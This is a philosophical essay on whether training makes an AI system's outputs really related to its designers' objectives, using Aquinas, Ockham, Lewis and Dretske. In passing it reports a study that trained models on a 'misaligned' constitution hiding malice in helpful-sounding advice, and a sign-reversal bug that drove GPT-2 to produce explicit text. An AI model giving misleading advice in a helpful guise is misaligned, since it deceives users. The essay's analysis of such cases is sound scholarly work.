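# Does training create a real relation between an AI system's outputs and its designers' objectives?

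## Real relations, relations made by the mind, and how a model is trained

People who build, study or use AI systems often say that an output serves or betrays what the designers wanted. Both remarks assert a relation between an output, such as a sentence produced by a chatbot, and the designers' objective, meaning whatever they were aiming at. Since the Middle Ages, philosophers have distinguished real relations from relations of reason. A real relation holds because of how its relata (the things it relates) are, whether or not anyone thinks of them together. A relation of reason exists only because a mind compares the relata or conceives them together.

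On one view, the relation between an AI system's outputs and its designers' objective is real, because training the system against that objective makes its outputs causally depend on it. On another view, the relation is made by the mind and exists only once an observer compares an output with the objective.

Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives true answers. Its designers hire raters to score the assistant's answers, then train it to score higher. Later, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant answers "Canberra". The answer is true, so it seems natural to say that it serves what the designers wanted. Someone who says this might be reporting a fact about the answer and the designers that held before anyone mentioned it, or might just be making a comparison.

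The relation between the assistant's answer and its designers' objective may be only a comparison made by the mind. A program that prints city names at random will sometimes print "Canberra", and that output matches what the designers wanted exactly as well as the assistant's answer does. Conformity is this kind of match between an output and an objective, however it came about. If "serves what they wanted" means only conformity, the assistant's training has no bearing on whether the remark is true. Anyone who thinks the assistant is more closely related to its designers than the random program is has to find the difference in how the answer was produced.

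### Aquinas's three kinds of relation

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, worked out the distinction to solve a problem about God. Christians call God "Lord", and nobody is a lord without subjects, so God became Lord when creatures came to exist. But Christian doctrine also holds that God does not change. Aquinas answers in the *Summa Theologiae* (part 1, question 13, article 7) that a relation has two ends and can be real at both, at one, or at neither.

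Self-identity is Aquinas's main example of a relation that is of reason at both ends. When we say that a thing is the same as itself, the mind takes one thing twice and relates it to itself as if it were two. He also includes every relation between something that exists and something that does not, since only a mind can supply the missing end, and the relations of genus and species, which come from how we sort things.

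Other relations are real at both ends, because they are based on something in each of the two things related. In relations of quantity, for example, one stick is twice as long as another because each has a length. Relations of action and passion (in the old sense of undergoing something) are also real at both ends. Aquinas's examples are a mover and what it moves, and a father and his son.

Knowledge is a mixed case. A botanist who studies a tree acquires a state of mind directed at the tree, but the tree doesn't change. Aquinas says that the relation is real in the knower and only of reason in the thing known. His other example is a column that stands to someone's right. The column has no right or left of its own, and if the person walks round to the other side, it is then on their left, though it hasn't changed. He thinks God's lordship is also a mixed case, because the change that makes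 "Lord" true of God is entirely in the creatures.

Aquinas rejects the idea that all relations are made by the mind, because things have an order and connection among themselves. In *Question VII* of *On the Power of God*, he compares the world to an army, whose good lies partly in how its parts relate to one another. He also limits the sources of real relations to two, quantity and the power to act or be acted on. Power is the source that matters for training. He argues that an effect always has an order to its cause, because it depends on the cause and gets its completion from it. A cause need not have a real relation to its effect, just as a man has no real relation to his portrait, though the portrait has one to him.

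It is not obvious which of these categories a trained assistant belongs in. Aquinas holds that a cause also has a real relation to its effect when it gains some good from the effect, or when it acts by undergoing change itself. Designers profit from the assistant and are changed by building it, so the relation may be real on both sides. This matters little to the disputed claim, which is about outputs, and those are on the effect's side.

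Another passage in *Question VII* makes the claim harder to defend. Aquinas says that two things can have an order to each other only if both exist, they are distinct, and each is the sort of thing that can be ordered to the other. "What the designers wanted" can easily fail the first condition. If the phrase means the assistant they pictured, one that never gives a false answer, it refers to something nobody has built, and a relation to it would be a relation between a being and a non-being. The second relatum has to be something that exists, such as the wish itself, understood as a state of the designers' minds.

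Even then, the designers may have dropped the wish or left the company by the time the user reads "Canberra". Aquinas counts the order between a present thing and a future one among relations of reason, because the future thing does not yet exist. A strict reader might say the same about a present answer and a past wish. A defender of the real relation can answer that causal relations routinely join what exists to what no longer exists, as they join a scar to the burn that caused it. This seems right, although it loosens the condition that both related things exist.

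### The craftsman and the house

Aquinas comes closest to the situation of designers in article 1 of *Question 16*, also in the *Summa*, where he asks whether truth is in things or only in minds. He writes that we call a house true when it resembles the form in the craftsman's mind. A thing, he says, is related *per se* (in its own right) to a mind on which it depends for its existence, and *per accidens* (incidentally) to a mind that is merely able to know it. A house is therefore related *per se* to its craftsman and *per accidens* to a passer-by. Aquinas holds that the relation to the craftsman is the one that determines whether the house is a true one without qualification.

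He puts the same thought in terms of measuring in article 2 of *Question One* of *On Truth*. The natural things we study measure our minds, in the sense that our beliefs have to conform to them. The direction reverses with a practical mind, which measures things because it causes them. He adds that human minds measure only artefacts.

On this account, the two outputs reading "Canberra" differ even though their text is identical. The assistant's answer depends on the designers who wanted true answers. The random program's output does not depend on them, so it is related to their minds only as something they could come to know. The account also distinguishes a designer from an auditor. An auditor who checks the assistant's answers against the company's published aims, however carefully, is in the same position as the passer-by.

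The analogy has serious limits. Aquinas's craftsman has the form of the house in mind and shapes the house by it. Nobody at the company had "Canberra" in mind, and perhaps nobody thought of the question. The designers had a general wish about answers and left the shaping to a numerical procedure that has no access to that wish. Much of the disagreement about trained systems is over whether anything like the craftsman's relation still holds despite both differences.

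### Ockham on relations

One might object that relations exist only in the mind, so training could not create a real one between the assistant's outputs and its designers' objectives. Some medieval philosophers held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Relations*, nearly all medieval philosophers denied that a relation is a single item shared by two things, because they thought that every feature outside the mind belongs to one bearer. Peter Auriol, in the early fourteenth century, concluded that relations exist only in apprehension, because without such shared items nothing in the world corresponds to our relational concepts.

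Albert the Great had replied to this sort of argument a generation earlier. Such arguments assume that our concepts have the same structure as whatever makes them apply, and Albert saw no reason to accept that. For example, the claim that Simmias is taller than Socrates requires two men and two heights. Medieval authors called such heights the foundations of the relation, and they exist whether or not anyone compares the men.

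William of Ockham, who wrote shortly after Auriol, held a view that sounds similar but has very different consequences. He agreed that relations, strictly speaking, are concepts and exist only in the mind, but he insisted that things are related independently of us. The intellect, he wrote, "does nothing to bring it about that the universe is one", and it no more makes nearby causes produce their effects than it makes fire hot. Two white things are alike simply because each is white. Ockham even said that a white thing really is similar to another although similarity is not really in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Aquinas had treated self-identity in a comparable way. For Aquinas, self-identity is a relation of reason, yet a man is really identical to himself because the unity that grounds the relation is real.

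So the slogan that relations are in the mind does little to settle whether training creates a real relation. If a real relation is one that holds because of how the related things are, Ockham accepts many real relations and objects only to counting them as additional things in the world. Someone could accept all of Ockham's account of relations and still hold that the assistant's answers are related to the designers' objective whether or not anyone thinks of them that way.

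Ockham's point also raises a problem for defenders of training, though. If likeness needs no observer, conformity plausibly needs none either. The designers want true answers and "Canberra" is true, so the output matches their objective before anybody looks. That counts against the idea that observers create the match. But the random program's output matches the objective just as independently of observers, so conformity could be real without being what training contributes.

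### A mind as relatum and a mind as maker

A relation can have a mind as one of its relata without being made by a mind. What the designers want is a state of their minds, so any relation to what they want involves minds. It doesn't follow that observers make the relation, or that it is a relation of reason.

Suppose Anna is afraid of her neighbour's dog. This relation has a mind at one end and would disappear if Anna's mind did, but it doesn't depend on anyone comparing her with the dog, or on Anna noticing that she is afraid. The stars of Orion, by contrast, belong to one constellation because people grouped them that way, though the only things related are stars. Whether a mind is one of the things related is therefore a separate question from whether a mind made the relation.

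Aquinas distinguishes these claims. In *Question One* he imagines that all intellects have vanished while things go on existing, and he says that nothing essential to truth would remain. Truth, as he understands it, is a conformity between a thing and an intellect, so it requires both. In *Question VII* he says that creatures depend on God's knowledge as an effect depends on its cause, but he denies that their existing consists in God's knowing them. He attributes that sort of view to those who thought that whatever appears to someone is so. An artefact can also depend on its designer's mind as a cause rather than as an observer.

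During training, raters compare outputs with an aim. A rater reads an answer, checks it against instructions and gives it a score. This comparison affects training by producing the score, which then leads to a change in the assistant. Someone could still argue that the comparison itself makes the relation. But no rater ever saw the "Canberra" that the user received months later. For comparison to make the relation in that case, someone would have to have compared that very answer with the aim, and perhaps no one ever did.

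### From an intention to an output

Training connects what designers want to what a system produces through several steps. The first is the designers' intention, a state of mind about what the system should do. In the example, they want it to give true answers. They then write the intention down as a specification, which may be a policy, a constitution (a document of principles for the model), or instructions for raters to give high scores to accurate answers and low scores to made-up ones. The specification can leave out part of what the designers want. For example, they may have a firm view about answers that are accurate but misleading and never mention it to the raters.

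A numerical procedure cannot directly use a sentence about accuracy. It needs a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the intention, which here is the raters' score. Raters are too slow to grade every answer that training requires, so developers often train a second model to predict the raters' scores and use its predictions instead, which adds another step between the designers and the assistant.

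The assistant itself is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers called weights. Current systems have billions of them. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the basic rule for a step is gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ (theta) is the whole list of weights and t counts the steps, so θₜ is the list before a step and θₜ₊₁ is the list after it. The loss L is a function that gives each possible setting of the weights a number, which is lower when the setting does better by the proxy. In the example, L can be the negative of the assistant's average score, so lowering the loss raises the score. The gradient of the loss at the current weights, ∇L(θₜ), has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The learning rate η (eta) is a small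 positive number that controls the size of the step, and the minus sign makes the step go in the direction that lowers the loss.

In a network with a single weight θ and loss L = (θ − 3)², the best value of θ is 3. If θ starts at 5, the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. If the best value had been 7, the same rule would have moved the weight to 5.4. Developers of real systems estimate the gradient from small batches of data and refine the rule in various ways, but the objective still affects the weights through L.

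When a model learns from labelled examples, developers supply the desired output for each input, and the loss measures how far the model's output is from it. In reward training, the model produces answers, raters or a scoring model grade them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely, without anyone supplying the right answer.

When training stops, the weights stay as the last update left them. The raters, their instructions and the designers' wishes play no further part unless the company trains the model again or places written instructions before the user's question. Given a question, the network uses its weights to compute probabilities for the next piece of text, then outputs a word. Any influence the training objective has on the answer "Canberra" must pass through the weights.

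The influence may also be modest for this word. Developers usually begin with a network they have already trained to predict large amounts of text, and it probably learned the capital of Australia during that training, before any rater had scored anything. The raters' scores plausibly changed how readily the assistant states the answer plainly, or invents one when it has none.

### The argument for a real relation

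With the steps of training in view, the case for a real relation is short:

1. Training makes a system's outputs depend on the designers' objective.
2. This dependence holds whether or not anyone compares the outputs with the objective.
3. A relation that rests on such dependence is real.
4. So the relation between the outputs and the designers' objective is real.

The claim that the dependence holds without anyone making a comparison seems the safest of these. If the company lost every record of the training run and nobody ever examined another answer, the weights would still be what the updates made them. The claim that dependence suffices for a real relation is Aquinas's principle about effects and causes. Ockham thought that causes produce their effects without any help from the intellect, so he could accept the substance of this claim while disliking the word "relation".

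The first premise is more open to doubt. "Depend" most naturally means counterfactual dependence, that the outputs would have been different if the objective had been different, and this must be shown. "Objective" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the intention, the specification or the proxy. The update rule contains only the proxy, which may screen off the intention, so that once the scores are fixed, the intention makes no further difference to the weights. The facts about training may also fit several candidate objectives equally well, leaving the objective indeterminate.

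There is another kind of gap between the conclusion and the remark that started the discussion. Suppose an engineer reverses a sign by mistake, so that each update lowers the score. The assistant learns to give the answers that raters like least. Its outputs depend on the score as much as before, but nobody would say that they serve what the designers wanted. Dependence is therefore common to outputs that serve the designers' wishes and outputs that betray them. This need not be a problem for the argument and may even help it, because it would explain why the random program, which doesn't depend on the designers' wishes at all, seems unable to betray them when it prints "Sydney".

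On the rival view, an output is related to an aim only when someone states the aim, compares the output with it and judges whether the output serves it. A holder of this view can accept the whole account of how training works. The scores and the designers are among the causes of the output, as are the electricity supply and the chips in the data centre, but on this view none of these causes relates the output to an *aim*. Aquinas's discussion of money offers a parallel. A coin has a price because people have agreed on one, and in *Question VII* he denies that the coin has any real relation to its price. "Serves what the designers wanted" might likewise be a label that people attach to outputs.

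Ordinary practice gives the rival view some support. An auditor can judge whether an answer meets the company's stated aim without knowing how the company trained the model, and can apply the same aim to a competitor's model. If the company revises its aim after release, answers that used to meet it may no longer do so, even though the model hasn't changed, much as the column goes from being on a person's right to being on their left when they walk around it.

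Unexamined outputs are harder for the rival view to explain. People check only a small fraction of what a widely used assistant produces, and on a strict version of the view, all the other answers neither serve nor betray any aim. That is difficult to believe of a false answer about a drug dose that no auditor reads. A defender of the view can reply that an output serves an aim when a comparison *would* find a match. But the result of that comparison depends on how the output and the aim already are, which is what it takes for a relation to be real. The reply therefore concedes that conformity is a real relation. It leaves the defender with the narrower thesis that there is no relation beyond the match, and that an answer which matches because of training is no more closely related to the designers' objective than one which matches by luck.

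## Would the outputs have differed if the objective had?

If training makes an assistant's outputs depend on the designers' objective, then at least some of its answers would have been different if the company had wanted and rewarded something other than truth. Philosophers have explained in some detail what such conditionals mean, and researchers who train models can test a few of them.

### What it means to depend

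In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis started from the idea that a cause makes a difference to what happens. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when having A with C requires less departure from the actual world than having A without C. One actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

Dependence can also hold between whole ranges of alternatives. Lewis's example is a working barometer, which would have shown a different reading for each different air pressure. The pressure doesn't depend on the reading, though. If the reading had been higher, we would say that the barometer was faulty, not that the pressure was higher. Similarly, if the assistant had answered "Sydney", it doesn't follow that its designers would have wanted false answers a year earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of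 Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis excluded such "backtracking" conditionals, which revise the past to fit a change in the present. So the outputs can depend on the designers' wish without the wish depending on the outputs, much as Aquinas thought that an effect is ordered to its cause but the cause need not be ordered to its effect.

Lewis measured how far an imagined situation departs from the actual one by overall similarity, and he accepted that the vagueness of similarity makes causation vague too. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) makes the comparison more definite by using interventions. To test whether X affects Y, an intervention changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions: the intervention alone must settle the value of X, it must not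 affect Y by a route that bypasses X, its own causes must not do so either, and it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged. A placebo effect violates the second condition, because giving patients a useless drug can help them recover even though the drug itself does nothing.

The effect on Y of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, is then a difference:

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

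The word "do" means that an intervention sets X to that value, rather than someone merely observing it. The size of the effect can vary with B.

For a trained assistant, X is the objective and Y is the answer to some question. B includes the starting weights, the training questions and their order, and the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all the "random" choices in a training run. B excludes raters' scores, which carry the objective into training and so have to change when it does. The test is to change the objective, keep B the same, retrain and compare the answers.

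### Why the dependence needs no observer

The test compares the answer from one run with the answer from the other, and doesn't require anyone to check either answer against the objective. A program with no copy of the objective could make the comparison, so the test doesn't favour the view that observers make the relation. Nobody needs to carry out the second run either. There is a fact about what it would have produced from the same code, starting weights and seed, even if nobody runs it to find out. The dependence of outputs on the objective therefore holds whether or not anyone compares them, as the second premise of the argument for a real relation requires.

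This would be less clear on some theories of causation. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another when bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. If they are right, every causal claim implicitly refers to agents. Their account has trouble with causes that no agent could manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that produces an earthquake. Woodward's interventions need no agent, so a power surge that altered only the stored scores would count as an intervention.

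Woodward's definition uses causal notions throughout, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, it cannot explain causation in terms of anything else. That hardly matters here, because the argument has to establish only what depends on what, not what causation ultimately is. It matters more that Woodward (2015) presents interventionism as a contribution to method and not as a set of theses about the metaphysics of causation. A defender of the real relation therefore can't cite him as having shown that causal relations are real in Aquinas's sense. Interventionism gives the defender a test whose outcome doesn't vary with who performs it, but the defender has to supply the metaphysics separately.

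An opponent could object that somebody chooses the alternative objective. Replacing a reward for true answers with a reward for true answers in a slightly warmer tone may change few answers, while replacing it with a reward for rhymes will change most of them. The opponent is right that the dependence is relative to the alternative chosen, but that doesn't make it a product of the mind. Simmias is taller than Socrates and may be shorter than the next man we choose, but our choice doesn't change anyone's height.

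### Two runs that differ only in the reward

The numbers in this example are invented. A company trains the same network twice, with the same questions and random seed. It rewards true answers in one run and answers that will please users in the other. It then asks both assistants 100 test questions and records each one's most probable answer. The answers differ on 30 questions and match on the other 70.

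The 30 answers depend on the objective, relative to this alternative. When a user asks whether it is safe to live on lemon juice for a month, the assistant trained for truth says no, and the other praises the user's willpower. Suppose 24 of the first assistant's 30 answers are true and 6 are false. The false answers depend on the objective as much as the true ones do, though they don't conform to it.

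Suppose also that all 70 shared answers are true, including "Canberra". These answers conform to what the designers wanted but don't depend on it, because the company would also have got them by rewarding pleasing answers. By this test, they are no more closely related to the wish for true answers than the city that a random program happens to print.

Recording only the most probable answer may hide some dependence. If one assistant gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and the other gives it 0.4, with the rest spread over other cities, both will usually print the same word, even though the reward has greatly changed the chance of that word. Lewis later extended his account to chancy events. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, an event depends on a cause if the event's chance would have been much lower without that cause. Some of the 70 answers might pass this weaker test.

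Some outputs might be caused by the designers' objective without depending on it. In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds his fire. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, since B would otherwise have killed the dictator, yet A plainly caused it. Lewis called such cases pre-emption and dealt with them by looking for intermediate events. The death depends on A's bullet in mid-flight, because by then B has decided not to shoot, and the bullet depends on A's having aimed. A chain of dependences therefore runs from A to the death, and none runs from B.

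Training can have the same structure. Suppose the starting network said that bats are blind, and rewarding true answers corrected it. If the company had rewarded pleasing answers instead, raters would have enjoyed the surprising fact that bats can see, and their scores would have corrected the network too. The corrected answer therefore doesn't depend on the reward for truth, even though that reward produced it. Lewis would solve this by saying that the answer depends on particular updates to the weights, which in turn depend on the reward for truth.

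This solution is less secure for weights than for bullets. A's bullet is clearly not the one B would have fired. But if both rewards would have changed the same weights in nearly the same way, it is hard to say whether the second run would have contained different updates or the same updates with a different cause. If they would have been the same updates, no link in the chain depends on the reward for truth, and the argument that the reward caused the answer fails.

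In a case of symmetrical overdetermination, two causes both operate and either alone would have been enough. This would happen if the company added the two scores together and either alone was enough to correct the answer about bats. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them. Decades later, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), he wrote that the simplest counterfactual analysis obviously breaks down.

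The network probably gave many of the 70 answers before reward training began and kept giving them under either reward. "Canberra" is likely one of these, since the network had probably learned it before any rater scored it. The two-run test alone cannot separate such answers from cases of pre-emption and overdetermination, but looking at the starting network's answers would help.

### Evidence from retrained models

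*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published approach to the two-run test with a written objective. The researchers wrote 11 constitutions, each a list of about ten first-person statements describing a character. The characters included a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The researchers used the same procedure to train three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, on each constitution.

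Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model with the constitution in its instructions answered a set of prompts in character, and the model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then trained the smaller model towards the in-character answers. In the second stage, that model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on these.

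To measure the result, they told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model judge which it had adopted. They collected 25,000 judgements over about 150 traits and turned them into Elo scores, the ratings that chess players get from wins and losses. The loving constitution lowered the scores of traits such as arrogance, while the misaligned one made the model more argumentative and less remorseful. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Training had reduced the differences that came from the starting models, and the constitution now accounted for much more of what the models had in common.

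That judge could be biased, since the same model, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher in the first training stage. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity. Their results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, don't have this problem because they come from the probabilities each model assigns to fixed answers. The table gives the percentage correct.

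| Model | Before training | Loving constitution | Misaligned constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

For each model, the two constitutions led to results about 11 points apart, with standard errors of just over one point. The misaligned constitution includes a statement about giving plausible information that may mislead, so the written objective affected whether answers were true. The gap was less consistent across the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Llama scored 65.3 after the loving constitution and 53.9 after the misaligned one, but Qwen scored 74.4 and 73.5.

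Qwen's score also fell from 54.7 to 47.4 under the loving constitution. Maiya and colleagues describe only the losses under the misaligned constitution as notable, but this drop is several times its standard error. The score seems to depend on the constitution, even though nothing in their description of the loving character calls for more errors.

The experiment measures how outputs depend on a specification, but it changes more than one thing at a time. The researchers used a shared set of prompts and also wrote new training prompts to suit each constitution. These new prompts are one way the specification took effect if "the specification" includes everything derived from the constitution, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constitution's text alone. The researchers also revised the constitutions after testing early models, so for a while the models influenced the constitutions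 too.

How much dependence we find also varies with how we describe an output. When the researchers asked several versions of Llama where to buy steroids, every published reply was a refusal, but one was sarcastic, one was casual and one used imagery of rivers and stone. The constitution affected the wording but apparently not whether the model refused, at least among the characters shown. The original model refused as well.

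*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) studied dependence on training data with much tighter control. Data attribution tries to predict how a model would have behaved if its training examples had been different. Earlier methods mostly predicted the average behaviour of new models trained on the altered data. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data to study one particular model.

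They give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is present as usual and 0 if it is missing. (These are not the network's own weights.) Let f(w) be the finished model's loss on some test item. Their prediction is

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ gᵢ (wᵢ − 1)

where f(1) is the loss with all the examples present and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight of example i changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two examples have rates of −0.02 and 0.005. Removing the first should raise the loss by 0.02 and removing the second should lower it by 0.005, so removing both should raise it by 0.015. The difficult part is finding the rates, because each example affects one update, which affects every update after it. MAGIC computes them exactly by working backwards through the actual training run.

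Ilyas and Engstrom then removed random sets of examples, retrained, and compared the true losses with their predictions. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the predicted and true losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. An earlier method's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 on the image task. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because straight-line estimates get worse further from the original training run.

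They predict the model's loss, not the text it would produce. On a question with a known answer, the loss reflects how probable the model makes that answer, so the dependence is probabilistic. It is also dependence on the training data. Data and objective overlap where labelled examples carry the objective, but deleting a hundredth of the examples is very different from replacing one objective with another. For the argument about real relations, the result matters mainly because it shows that a counterfactual question about one particular model can have a definite, checkable answer, which researchers can often predict from the actual training run.

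### A run with the sign reversed

The reversed sign imagined earlier had a real counterpart at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and training raised the quantity

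R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the predicted human score for a continuation, π is the probability the model in training assigns to it, and ρ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting from ordinary text.

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward r. This alone would usually have led to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training favoured low-scoring text that stayed close to natural language. Labellers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced only text of that kind, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

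These outputs depended very closely on the reward. They even depended on what the researchers disliked, because a different instruction about explicit text would presumably have led the model to produce something else. But they were the opposite of what anyone wanted. Unlike the random program's outputs, they depended on the objective but didn't conform to it.

So bare dependence can't be what people mean when they say that an output serves an objective. Dependence is also too common. Lewis intended his analysis to cover every cause of an event, not just the important ones, and an assistant's answers have many causes. In the invented example, a third run with the same reward and a new seed might change 12 of the 100 answers. Those 12 depend on the seed, but nobody would say that they serve it.

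If we say that an output serves an objective when it both depends on the objective and matches it, we exclude the random program and the reversed sign, but not lucky matches. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth, so tiny changes in the data can have erratic effects. Suppose the company multiplies every score by 1.001, so that it favours the same answers as before, and in an erratic run this happens to change "Sydney" to "Canberra". The new answer is true and depends on the exact reward, but it isn't true *because* the company rewarded truth.

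Lewis mentions a richer pattern when he discusses control. A person controls an outcome when, over a fairly wide range of alternatives, the outcome depends on what they do and what they do depends on which outcome they want. In training, this would mean that if the designers had wanted pleasing answers, they would have got them, and likewise for brief or cautious ones. The reversed sign fails this test because the team would have got the reverse of whatever it asked for. The lucky "Canberra" fails it too. This pattern seems much closer to what "serves" means, but it concerns how outputs would vary across many objectives, so a single pair of runs cannot establish it.

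The weaker relation is still useful because it separates outputs that the designers' objective helped to produce from outputs that merely match it. A full account of betrayal would also need a standard that the output fails to meet. Theories on which things have functions they can fail to perform are attractive partly because they include such a standard.

### Aims that don't exist

A follower of Aquinas could object that even this weaker relation is only a relation of reason, because it involves things that don't exist. These include the perfect assistant the designers pictured and, if they have since changed their minds, their wish for it. Counterfactual dependence seems to add another, the second training run that nobody carried out.

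The second run is the easiest of these to deal with, because imagining it is only a way to describe the relation, which holds between an actual reward and an actual answer. Lewis explained such conditionals in terms of other possible worlds, which he believed were as real as ours. Most philosophers who use his framework don't share that belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the argument about training doesn't require it.

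The designers' past wish, or the document that recorded it, influenced the weights, so the perfect assistant isn't one of the things related either. On Lewis's view, events typically depend on earlier events and not on later ones. If someone builds a perfectly truthful assistant in ten years, it will have had no effect on today's answers. The same reasoning covers designers who leave or change their minds. If training ended in March and the designers changed their minds in June, an answer given in July is the same as it would have been if they hadn't. A written specification may survive, so that one of the things related still exists, but its survival makes no difference to the answer unless the company also shows it to the assistant.

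This reply is sound, I think no defender of the real relation can do without it, and it has a price.

 

The defender has to allow real relations to things in the past, and also has to give up the claim that outputs have a real relation to the designers' present wishes. The July answer depends on what the designers wanted in March, and can only conform or fail to conform to what they have wanted since June. If a company revises its policy on drug advice and leaves the model alone, it can't claim that the model's answers depend on the new policy, even if every one of them complies.

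The defender also gives up a relation to the objective itself. On this account the outputs are related to an episode of wanting, and what the designers wanted only helps describe that episode. But a want can have effects that have little to do with its content. A dinner guest who badly wants to impress his host may become so nervous that he spills his wine. He would not have spilled it without the wish, but the spill does nothing to fulfil it.

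## Covariation that nobody needs to notice

The guest's spill depends on his wish to impress his host, but he might have spilled the wine in the same way if he had badly wanted to win an argument. A relation to *what* someone wanted plausibly requires a pattern in which different wants go with different results. Covariation is such a pattern. Two things covary when differences in one go with differences in the other across a range of cases.

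### How covariation differs from dependence

Unlike dependence, covariation is symmetric. If high barometer readings go with high air pressure, high pressure goes with high readings. So if assistants' outputs covary with companies' objectives, the objectives covary with the outputs just as much. The covariation alone doesn't show which affects the other, and companies do sometimes adjust their objectives to suit what their models can do.

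Covariation also comes in degrees. A stopped barometer doesn't covary with the pressure at all, a sticky one does so loosely, and a good one almost perfectly. On Lewis's basic account, by contrast, one event either depends on another or doesn't.

Finally, two things can covary because they share a cause. Low barometer readings go with storms, though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure produces both. Suppose that rich AI companies tend to announce that they want truthful assistants and to buy carefully checked data. Companies that announced this aim would then tend to have more truthful assistants, even if the difference came entirely from the data. Comparing companies is therefore a poor way to find out what an objective contributes to training.

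### Information without a reader

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on covariation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He argued that information existed long before there were minds to interpret it. In a temperate climate, a tree adds roughly one ring a year, so the number of rings covaries with the tree's age. The rings carry information about age even in a forest that nobody has entered. A person who counts them can learn the tree's age, but the covariation doesn't depend on the counting. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* places Dretske's work in a wider attempt to explain how a physical agent's inner states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact".

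Dretske's definition is strict. A signal carries the information that a claim is true if the claim's probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. Suppose a species of tree sometimes skips a ring in a drought but never adds an extra one. Eighty rings then carry the information that the tree is at least eighty years old, but not that it is exactly eighty.

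The receiver's knowledge in this definition affects only how much someone can learn from the rings, so it doesn't make the covariation depend on an observer. A forester who planted the tree learns nothing about its age from the rings, but the number of rings still varies with the tree's age as closely as before.

A looser definition is common in science. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) say that an internal state carries information about something when the state depends on it statistically, whether or not anything uses the information. By that standard, a person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are. An assistant's outputs could also carry information about its designers' objective, and information theory provides a measure of how much.

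### Measuring covariation in bits

Suppose a company tosses a fair coin to decide whether to reward true answers or pleasing ones. Whichever it chooses, 90 per cent of training runs would produce an assistant that gives the answer the objective favours. After training, a user asks whether it is safe to live on lemon juice. The true answer is "no" and the pleasing one is "yes".

The calculation starts from surprise. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, which is the number of times we have to halve 1 to reach p. An outcome with probability ½ has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability ¼ has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes:

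H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

For the coin toss this is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, which is the uncertainty about the objective before anyone sees an answer.

Now suppose the assistant says "no". Across all possible runs, 45 per cent reward truth and lead to "no", while 5 per cent reward pleasing answers and still lead to "no". So nine in ten of the runs that lead to "no" rewarded truth. The remaining uncertainty is

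H(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The answer "yes" leaves the same uncertainty, 0.47 bits. The mutual information between objective and answer is the average reduction in uncertainty, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the answer always followed the objective, and 0 if the answer followed it half the time.

We get the same result if we start with uncertainty about the answer. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely overall, so that uncertainty is 1 bit, and learning the objective reduces it to 0.47 bits. Covariation is symmetric in that learning either the answer or the objective reduces uncertainty about the other by exactly the same amount, which is why the measure is called *mutual*.

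If a second question works in the same way, and its answer varies independently of the first once the objective is fixed, the two answers together carry about 0.74 bits of information about the objective. That is less than twice 0.53, because the second answer partly repeats the first. With enough such answers the total approaches 1 bit, so a relation too weak to detect in any single output can be strong across a large collection.

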